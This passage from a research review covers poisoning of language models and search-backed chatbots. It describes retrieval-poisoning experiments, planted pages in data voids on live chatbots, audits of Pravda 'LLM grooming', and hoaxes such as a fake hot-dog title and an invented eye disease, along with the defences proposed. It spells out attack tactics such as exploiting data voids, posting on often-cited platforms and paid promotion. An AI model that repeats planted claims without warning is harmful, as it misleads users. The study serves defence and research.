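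Training on the true capitals restored the direct answer. In models where false statements had replaced the true ones, the true capital won at least 96.4% of comparisons after correction. But in the game, these corrected models picked the right city on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. After the same correction, models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4%, and models whose earlier training had mixed true and false statements scored 82.7%. These results come from three runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Similar tests on other models were inconclusive because even their unpoisoned versions failed the game after correction.

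Correction also requires someone to know which claim is false. A developer can check a model's answers about national capitals against a list, but nobody keeps one for village foundries. Graf and colleagues propose defences that don't need such a list, such as removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing older and newer copies of a page to find added text. These would help against planted comments, but they wouldn't stop someone from publishing a false history of Hallowby on their own website.

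Putting accurate text in the prompt worked better in one small test. Tian and Rizoiu gave a correct description of the legal categories to the models trained on the bushfire posts, then asked about the fires again. None of the 12 answers claimed there had been arson arrests, although three still gave a wrong number of charges. The models' weights hadn't changed, so a document in the prompt can sometimes override a claim learned in training.

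## Tests of planted pages in systems that search before answering

If an accurate document in the prompt can override a claim the model learned in training, a false one may do the same. An attacker who targets search needs only a false page that the system retrieves and the model then uses, rather than thousands of documents. Researchers have tested this on private document collections and on live chatbots.

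### Five texts among 2.7 million

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, attacked systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means retrieving documents and putting them in a model's prompt. In these experiments, the retriever, the part of the system that finds the documents, turned the question and every text in the database into lists of numbers, compared them, and gave the model the *k* texts most similar to the question.

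If a system retrieves the *k* texts most similar to the question, a planted text reaches the prompt when fewer than *k* other texts are more similar. Less similar texts don't dilute its effect, however many there are.

For each target question, the researchers chose a false answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. They added five false texts per question to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. The simulated attacker couldn't read the database or send queries to the retriever or the model. On questions from Natural Questions, the system still gave the chosen false answer 97% of the time. Five earlier attack methods each succeeded less than 70% of the time.

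This is a strict measure of success, because the system had to give the attacker's answer, not just a wrong one. The attack also seems to work when the database contains honest documents. In the paper's example, the database includes a text that correctly names Sam Altman as the head of OpenAI.

But the researchers put the false texts straight into the database. A page on the open web has to enter a search engine's index and then rank above other pages, which is harder for a question about OpenAI than for one about the Hallowby foundry. The researchers also tested old models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

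### Repeating the claim, answering correctly or abstaining

A system that retrieves a false text may repeat it, give the correct answer anyway, or abstain, which means declining to answer. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, measured how the design of the system affects these three outcomes. They tested every combination of two question sets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three arrangements of databases, four ways of splitting documents into passages, and two models:

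2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 432

The researchers used 100 pairs of similar questions from the two sets and wrote false passages to match. They then fitted a regression to estimate the average effect of each design choice.

The choice of model had the largest effect on false answers in this test. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b repeated the false claim about 17 percentage points more often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout. It abstained 8.0 points less often and answered correctly 8.8 points less often, so about half of its extra false answers replaced abstentions and half replaced correct answers.

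The choice of retriever mattered nearly as much. Compared with a retriever that matches keywords, one that follows links between related documents reduced false answers by 14.3 points, while abstentions rose by 7.8 points and correct answers by 6.5. A retriever that compares meanings reduced false answers by 7.3 points and gave the largest rise in correct answers, 9.8 points. Pereira and colleagues tried only one kind of attack, so these rankings may not hold for others. The differences between retrievers also varied greatly between the two question sets.

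Retrieving more passages did not protect the system. When it retrieved five instead of two, the chance that a false passage was among them rose by 9.2 points, and abstentions fell by 5.4 points. Retrieving more may help even less with a niche question, because once the system has found the three genuine Hallowby pages, any further results can only be irrelevant or planted.

The researchers also varied how many databases the system searched and how many of those contained false passages. Adding a clean second database reduced false answers by 4.4 points and raised correct ones by 6.0. Poisoning that second database as well increased false answers by 6.2 points. The net effect of going from one poisoned database to two is therefore only

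6.2 − 4.4 = 1.8 points

This suggests that the balance between false and honest passages matters more than the number of either. The clean database was a copy of the original documents, so it added no independent evidence. Repetition alone made correct answers more likely, and an attacker can also repeat false passages.

### One page in each of 56 data voids

Guerra and colleagues ran the test on live chatbots. They wrote 90 invented claims and kept 56 that they judged harmless and that fell in a data void. One was that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow 2026 are always red. Before publishing anything, they asked ChatGPT about 23 of the claims. Its answers denied 17 and connected the other six to real concepts.

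The researchers then published a single page of 700 to 1,000 words for each claim, with invented names and details as markers. After 25 days, they put 56 questions about the claims to ChatGPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They asked each question in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 responses.

Planted content appeared in 156 responses, or 31.0%. The result depended heavily on how visible the page was. Twenty pages were on an established website (high visibility), 21 were on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google (medium), and 15 were on new sites that they left for search engines to discover (low). None of the low-visibility pages appeared in any response. Without them, the rate rises to 156 of 369 responses, or 42.3%. Of the other 41 pages, 33 appeared in at least one of their nine responses, and one appeared in all nine.

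In these figures, an attack succeeds if the page or its content appears in the response at all, even if the response doubts the claim. The 31% therefore doesn't measure how often responses endorsed an invented claim. Of the 156 responses, 144 cited the page, five used its content without a link, and seven only listed it.

The researchers therefore looked for warnings, such as a remark that no official source confirmed the information, in the 149 responses that cited or used a page. Of these responses, 40 (26.8%) contained one. The other 109 make up 21.6% of all responses and 29.5% of those about the more visible pages. These percentages are better estimates of how often one page shaped an answer without any sign of doubt. But they may still be too high as a measure of endorsement, because the researchers checked for hedging near the source and not whether the answer as a whole accepted the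 claim.

### Results by type of void

The 56 claims cover five types of data void, adapted from the report by Golebiewski and boyd. The shares in the table come from adding up the results that Guerra and colleagues give for each claim. The odds ratios come from their regression, which adjusts for visibility and other factors. A ratio above 1 means planted content was more likely to appear for that type than on average across the five types.

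| Type of void | Example of an invented claim | Responses with planted content | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Small aircraft at a recent air show are always red | 44 of 90 (49%) | 3.57 |
| New term | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" are spaces without sensors or tracking | 33 of 99 (33%) | 1.19 |
| Outdated term | "Heart balm actions", once a kind of lawsuit, now protect the emotional security of pregnant women | 31 of 108 (29%) | 1.10 |
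| Renamed concept | "Pig-bucket expenditure" is a name for pork-barrel spending | 29 of 108 (27%) | 0.74 |
| Conspiracy question | Governments use 5G towers to move people to rural areas | 19 of 99 (19%) | 0.29 |

Only breaking news and conspiracy questions differed clearly from the average. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent pages about recent events, and that loaded questions make chatbots more cautious, but didn't test either explanation. Chatbots' answers also included warnings about the breaking-news claims more often than average, and about the outdated terms less often.

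Of the five types, outdated terms and renamed concepts are the closest to the Hallowby question, which is about a real subject with a few genuine pages, though neither matches it exactly. In both types, older or better-known material can compete with the planted page. Their rates were a little lower than those for new terms, which have no competing material, but the difference could easily be due to chance. One breaking-news claim was linked to the Epstein files, which the press had covered heavily, and its page appeared in only one of nine responses. That is a single case, and the study has no systematic comparison with well-covered subjects.

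Results also varied a lot between claims of the same type. After the regression accounted for the type of void, visibility, subject area, writing style, chatbot and tone, about 37% of the remaining variation came from differences between individual claims. The average for a type therefore only weakly predicts the result for any one question.

### What the user asks, and which chatbot

Every question in the study contained the planted term or claim. For the air show, the user asked why so many small aircraft were red. Guerra and colleagues assume that the user has already heard of the subject, for example from a parents' forum that recommends an invented supplement called Ulvexa. They would test "Is Ulvexa safe for children?" but not "Which supplements are safe?" So the 31% does not estimate how often planted pages affect answers to ordinary questions.

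This limit matters less for a subject with a rare name, because anyone who asks why the Hallowby foundry closed has to type "Hallowby". But that question doesn't mention an insurance fire. In a further test, the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, and the share of responses with planted content rose from 31.0% to 38.7%. A user who asks whether Edith Marl burned the foundry down is probably more likely to get the false page than one who asks why it closed.

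A sceptical tone made little difference to whether planted content appeared. It appeared in 28% of responses to sceptical questions, 31% to neutral ones and 34% to excited ones, and these differences may be due to chance. The researchers could rule out any tone doubling or halving the odds relative to the average. Tone had a clearer effect on warnings. Among responses that cited or used a planted page, chatbots gave a warning in 18 of 44 (41%) when the question was sceptical, compared with 8 of 50 (16%) when it was neutral.

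The three chatbots also had similar overall rates, between 30% and 33%, and Guerra and colleagues conclude that users can't protect themselves much by switching. However, the chatbots differed widely in their rates for each type of site. Gemini's responses included planted content 78% of the time when the page was on the established site, but only 14% when it was on one of the new sites submitted to Google. The figures were 38% and 43% for ChatGPT, and 52% and 30% for Sonar Pro. On these figures, a user who switched from ChatGPT to Gemini would be less exposed to planted pages on new sites but more exposed to those on established ones. Users rarely know where a false page is, so it is hard to advise them on which chatbot to use.

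### Ten chatbots and an invented protocol

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) posted on platforms where ordinary people can publish, instead of setting up their own websites. In March and April 2026, they studied ten chatbots with built-in search: ChatGPT, Grok, Perplexity, Google AI and six Chinese services.

The first experiment compared three topics. One was an invented engineering concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which had not appeared on the web before. Another was an invented split keyboard. The third was a real, much-discussed question, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. For each topic, the researchers published nine articles containing invented institutions and figures as markers, and queried the chatbots daily for a week.

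Eight of the ten chatbots cited the invented protocol within seven days. Over the week and across all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 responses cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a marker. The table gives the rates for each topic, counting only responses from the day a chatbot first cited one of the articles.

| Topic | Chatbots that cited an article | Responses that cited one | Responses that repeated a marker |
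|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (63%) | 66 of 205 (32%) |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (19%) | 3 of 85 (4%) |

The table makes the articles look more successful than they were, because it leaves out the chatbots that never cited them and, for the other chatbots, the days before they first cited one. If the 1,004 responses were divided evenly among the three topics, then over the whole week about 39% of responses about the protocol cited one of the articles, compared with 9% for the keyboard and 5% for junior programmers.

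This is the best evidence here that existing coverage protects a subject on live chatbots, but it is weak because the topics differ in other ways. The keyboard was just as new to the web as the protocol, yet it did much worse. This may be because the questions were about which keyboard to buy, and the chatbots could draw on thousands of pages about real keyboards. Liu and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of existing coverage from the effects of the topic and the kind of question.

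The experiment also shows that citing a page doesn't always mean using its content. Once Grok had cited an article about the protocol, 30 of 32 responses cited one and 17 repeated a marker. Of Perplexity's 35 responses, 13 cited an article and none repeated a marker. An audit that counted only links would understate the difference between the two systems.

### Invented shops, toys and places

Liu and colleagues then tested ten more invented topics, with three posts about each. They asked all ten chatbots three questions about each topic every day for a week, which gave 2,100 responses. Of these, 680 (32.4%) cited a planted post and 604 (28.8%) repeated a marker.

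Three of the topics were small businesses, like a village foundry. Responses cited posts about an invented snack shop 51% of the time and repeated a marker 48% of the time. The figures were 36% and 32% for a bookshop, and 35% and 30% for a late-night soymilk stall. Three posts, the same number as the honest pages about Hallowby, were enough to put specific invented details into 30% to 48% of responses. None of the three businesses had honest pages about it that could contradict the posts.

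Citation rates varied widely between topics and chatbots. An invented photography project reached 58%, while a scented storage box was never cited, apparently because the chatbots took its name to mean something else. DeepSeek cited none of the posts. The researchers expect the exact rates to change as companies update their products.

Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often responses repeated an invented figure but called it unconfirmed, so their 28.8% is not directly comparable with the share of responses that Guerra and colleagues found had no warning.

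### The number of pages and where they are

Liu and colleagues compared different numbers of posts on a single platform. Across all ten chatbots, one post produced 24 citations and 20 posts produced 128, about five times as many. They used a different invented topic for each number of posts, so some of the difference may come from the topics.

The site a page appeared on seems to have mattered more than the number of pages. For five little-known travel destinations, the researchers wrote pairs of articles with conflicting details. They put one article on a site the chatbots often cited and the other on a site the chatbots rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the chatbots picked up the article on the often-cited site first. The researchers then added more articles to the other sites. The most successful of these sites needed 20 articles before any chatbot cited one or repeated its details.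 Forty articles on a self-hosted blog produced no citations within a week.

The researchers warn against treating these numbers as a general rule, because they tested only five pairs and the topics and sites varied together. Still, the results suggest that if the Hallowby history society publishes on its own small website, a false account on a popular platform could enter answers while the society's page does not. The simple competition formula doesn't describe this contest well, because it only compares numbers of pages, and a chatbot might retrieve only the false page or only the honest one.

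A false answer can also persist after its source is deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted all the articles from their first experiment after eleven days, but some chatbots were still citing them when the measurements ended four days later. The search systems had probably kept old copies.

People already sell this kind of influence. The researchers paid a vendor $14 to publicise an invented research method. Within an hour of the posts going up, the Chinese chatbot Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. One purchase doesn't show how often such services work.

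### Defences

Zou and colleagues tested paraphrasing and a perplexity filter, which looks for odd text, and found both insufficient as defenses. A fluent false page about a foundry looks much like a fluent true one. The false page also contains no hidden instructions, so a scan for prompt injection would not detect it.

Abstention works when the system finds no evidence. ChatGPT denied most of the invented claims before the planted pages existed, but one page was often enough to change that. A system that answers whenever it finds a relevant page therefore has little protection. Pereira and colleagues found that the model that abstained more also gave more correct answers, but their questions had known answers in the database. Under a stricter rule, a chatbot that refused to rely on a few obscure pages would also withhold the true story of the Hallowby flood.

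A chatbot could keep a claim available but warn that only one website makes it and no other source confirms it. The chatbot wouldn't need to know whether the claim is true to give this warning accurately, so warnings are more practical than fact-checking for niche subjects. Chatbots currently give warnings too rarely. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, about three-quarters of the responses that cited or used a planted page had none. Warnings may also have limited effect on readers. Guerra and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people grew tired of generic warnings or changed their beliefs only slightly.

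A system could also rely on a claim only if several independent sources support it. This is difficult in a data void, because there may be no other sources. It could also fail for Hallowby, where three pages tell the same story but the blog post repeats the history society's account. If the test of independence is strict, there might be too few sources for the system to accept that the flood happened. With a loose test, the system would count five posts by one attacker as five independent sources. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for near-identical posts, clusters of posts published at almost the same time, and accounts that suddenly change subject. Nobody has measured how many planted pages these signals would catch, or how many honest ones they would flag.

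Developers can also give more weight to trusted sources, and chatbots already rely heavily on certain sites. Liu and colleagues collected 17,211 citations from chatbots' answers to 120 questions. Each chatbot's 20 most-cited sites received between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (the Chinese chatbot Wenxin) of its citations. But on average, about 13 of those 20 sites let ordinary users publish, so giving more weight to a whole site also gives more weight to whatever a new user posts there.

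Liu and colleagues propose limiting how much any one site can contribute and giving less weight to recent posts on sites open to everyone. They haven't tested these ideas, and they note that a limit could harm answers to narrow questions that legitimately depend on a specialised source, such as the history society's website. Guerra and colleagues think that telling a planted page from a genuine niche one may ultimately take human judgement, which is expensive to provide for every obscure question.

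## Audits and reported cases of thinly sourced chatbot answers

Researchers who plant their own pages know exactly what to look for and can count how often they fail. Auditors of live chatbots instead check whether the chatbots repeat false claims that others have already published. The best-known dispute over such audits concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages.

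### NewsGuard's figure of one in three

The Pravda network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, on sites that people find very hard to use. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, inferred that the network was writing for machines and coined the term "LLM grooming", as it recalls in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*.

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false narratives from the Pravda network, and seven of the chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. The chatbots repeated the false narrative in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2%, and were inconclusive in the other 18.2%, according to The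 Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

An earlier NewsGuard audit had produced a similar figure with narratives from a different Russian network. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 152 of the 570 answers stated the false claim outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. NewsGuard counted both, which gives 31.75%. Without the disclaimed answers, the figure is 26.7%.

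Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that Pravda was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning content found through search, and the chatbots' direct citations of Pravda support this. Other organisations turned it into a claim about training. For example, Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states that developers' training data incorporates Pravda's content. NewsGuard's audit didn't test this claim, but it may be true, especially since DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors using Pravda sites as sources.

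### An audit that found one in twenty

For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They adapted five prompts from NewsGuard's report and wrote three about broad claims that major media had already debunked. The other five closely followed details that appeared only in Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. They ran each prompt on each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

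Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to disinformation, and the rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one of the 30 identified the site itself as a source of disinformation.

NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the 34 citations, and the researchers' own narrow prompts produced the other 20. The three widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda citations should have appeared across all kinds of prompts. They conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly when reputable sources have published nothing on the subject.

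### How the questions determine the rate

Each prompt produced 32 answers, so these counts convert into rates:

- widely debunked claims: 0 of 96 answers cited Pravda
- NewsGuard's prompts: 14 of 160, or 9%
- narrow prompts written by the researchers: 20 of 160, or 12.5%

The overall figure of 8% is an average, so it depends on how many prompts of each kind the researchers included. With a different mix, they could have reported zero or 12.5% from the same chatbots on the same day. Neither the 8% figure nor NewsGuard's can be used to estimate how often an ordinary user sees Russian disinformation, because nobody knows how often users ask such questions.

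Still, the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 5% and 33.5%. Even if all 21 false answers had come from NewsGuard's five prompts, the rate on those prompts would have been only 13%. NewsGuard also tested less widely used chatbots. AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025) lists Inflection's Pi and You.com's assistant among those tested. And the second audit took place almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published, which gave companies time to react.

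Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard didn't release its full prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and that it mixed claims the chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. The published breakdown does separate debunked claims from repeated ones. But if NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a claim with a disclaimer as repeats, as it had in the earlier audit, its figure would be higher than one based on the researchers' stricter definition.

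The data-void explanation fits the citations better than the false answers. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 false answers, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. At least 17 of the false answers didn't use a Pravda link as support. Gemini may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or simply agreed with the prompt, and the audit can't show which.

Grooming and data voids can also overlap as explanations, because someone who deliberately filled a void would produce the same pattern of citations. Alyukov and colleagues thought deliberate filling unlikely, because the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles on many subjects will probably fill some voids unintentionally.

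Some propagandists do target chatbots. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* relays a Bloomberg report on leaked plans from a sanctioned Russian contractor. The plans included more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website posing as an American think tank that published about a hundred pro-Israel reports in nine days. The plans and the website are evidence of intent, but they don't show that any chatbot's answer changed. Alyukov and colleagues also note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

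### Later audits

In July 2026, the British think tank Demos reported on 3,000 answers from five models about claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet. About one answer in six supported the claims and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), which relays a report in The Observer. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that chatbots cited Pravda in response to two of 30 queries run by the German broadcaster NDR.

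Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately used only questions that fall in data voids. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which only Russian state-aligned sites had reported. Out of 128 answers each, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claims in 70% and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of these answers added a warning or a rebuttal. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral did so in 48%, or about 34% of all its answers.

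| Audit | Source of the questions | Answers | Share that supported the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's earlier audit | 19 narratives from a network of 167 sites | 570 | 27%, or 32% with disclaimed answers |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 narratives from Pravda | Not given | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, ten of them narrow | 416 | 5% |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | About 17% |
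| Global Disinformation Index | Known data voids | 256 | About 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) |

The auditors asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got four kinds of answer: that there was no evidence of a Russian takeover, the takeover claim reported with a warning, the claim reported without one, and the claim stated as fact. If they asked every question eight times, the 128 answers per model cover only 16 questions.

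The Global Disinformation Index also ran a small causal test, which none of the other audits did. It compared 34 matched pairs of answers from Claude, with and without a blocklist that removed 191 sites from its search. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the blocklist and for one with it. Claude agreed with the false claim about equally often in both conditions (10 answers in one and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to rule out a benefit from blocking, but the results suggest that a claim can reach an answer from sites that no blocklist includes.

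All these problems carry over to estimates of how many people see such answers. The American Sunlight Project calculated that chatbots give users in the European Union at least 504,060 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It multiplied estimates of news-related chatbot use by a rate of 18% from another organisation's audit. A rate of 5% would give about 140,000.

### One page about hot dogs

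In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that he had invented. He told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating it as fact within 24 hours. Futurism reports that Google's Gemini chatbot and its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers included a warning that the page might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire", which seemed to make the chatbots take it more seriously.

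This claim almost certainly reached chatbot answers through search, because a day is too short to train a model on a new page and release it. The security writer Bruce Schneier nevertheless titled his 2026 post discussing the case *Poisoning AI Training Data*.

Germain had no control page, but he had invented the championship, so answers that repeated it could be traced to his page. It is less clear from the test why Claude behaved differently. Claude may have retrieved the page and treated it as unreliable, or it may never have found it.

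The page also had no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for the topic was a flat line. Germain repeated the trick with a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. While interviewing him, the Scientific American presenter searched for the subject, and Google's AI Overview described two of his invented officers.

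Then Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that his BBC article and several blog posts had by then given his claim too much support, even though the BBC article said the claim was false. By 25 February, coverage of the hoax had filled the gap in sources that made it possible, and a reader of Schneier's blog found that the chatbot Grok was describing the original page as a deliberate fake.

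### Google's change of policy

On 15 May 2026, Google expanded the definition of spam in its search rules to include attempts to manipulate its AI-generated answers. Google warns that sites breaking the rules may rank lower or disappear from results. News reports, including *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026), connected the change to the BBC investigation. The only reason Google gives in its *Latest documentation updates* is that it wanted to make clear that its spam policies cover all of Google Search.

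PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, notes that the change applies existing rules to AI answers and that Google may take years to detect new kinds of manipulation reliably. The existing rules cover a network like Pravda fairly well, because they prohibit mass-producing pages by copying and machine-translating other sites' content. A single page claiming that Edith Marl burned down the Hallowby foundry would be much harder to catch. If its author wrote it to change Google's AI answers, it would seem to break the new wording, but Google would have to recognise that purpose in what looks like ordinary local history. The policy also doesn't bind other companies' chatbots.

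### An invented eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in 2024 her team uploaded two fake papers about it to a preprint server, which hosts research that no journal has reviewed. She also mentioned the disease in a few blogs. The papers included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and stated that they were made up.

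Chatbots suggested the disease anyway. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that they first answered a question about pink eyelids with conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen. Many documents cover sore eyes, but her follow-up answers narrowed the question until the planted documents were among the few that matched it.

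The chatbots supplied the name themselves, so they must have got it from a document, but it is unclear whether they did so through training or search. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data from Common Crawl. But she also says the chatbots picked up the blogs immediately, which sounds more like search, and she notes that such systems take in live information from the internet. She doesn't report a test with search switched off.

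A peer-reviewed journal article later cited one of the fake papers and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, though it added no evidence for the disease. Osmanovic Thunström believes the article made the models more likely to present the disease as real.

### Failures that nobody reports

Germain's test proves that one page can be enough to put a false claim into the answers of several major chatbots. We can't tell from it how often this works, because he chose a subject with no competing pages, and a journalist whose page had no effect would probably not have had a story. Notopoulos's failed attempt became known largely because it followed a famous success.

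Suppose 1,000 people each publish a false page and 100 of them succeed. If half of the people who succeed publicise it, but only 1% of those who fail do, the public will hear of 50 successes and 9 failures. About 85% of reported attempts will have worked, compared with 10% of all attempts. The real reporting rates are unknown, so nobody can calculate a success rate from even a large collection of such stories. Experimenters can avoid the problem by listing their pages in advance and counting every one, as Guerra and colleagues did with their 56.
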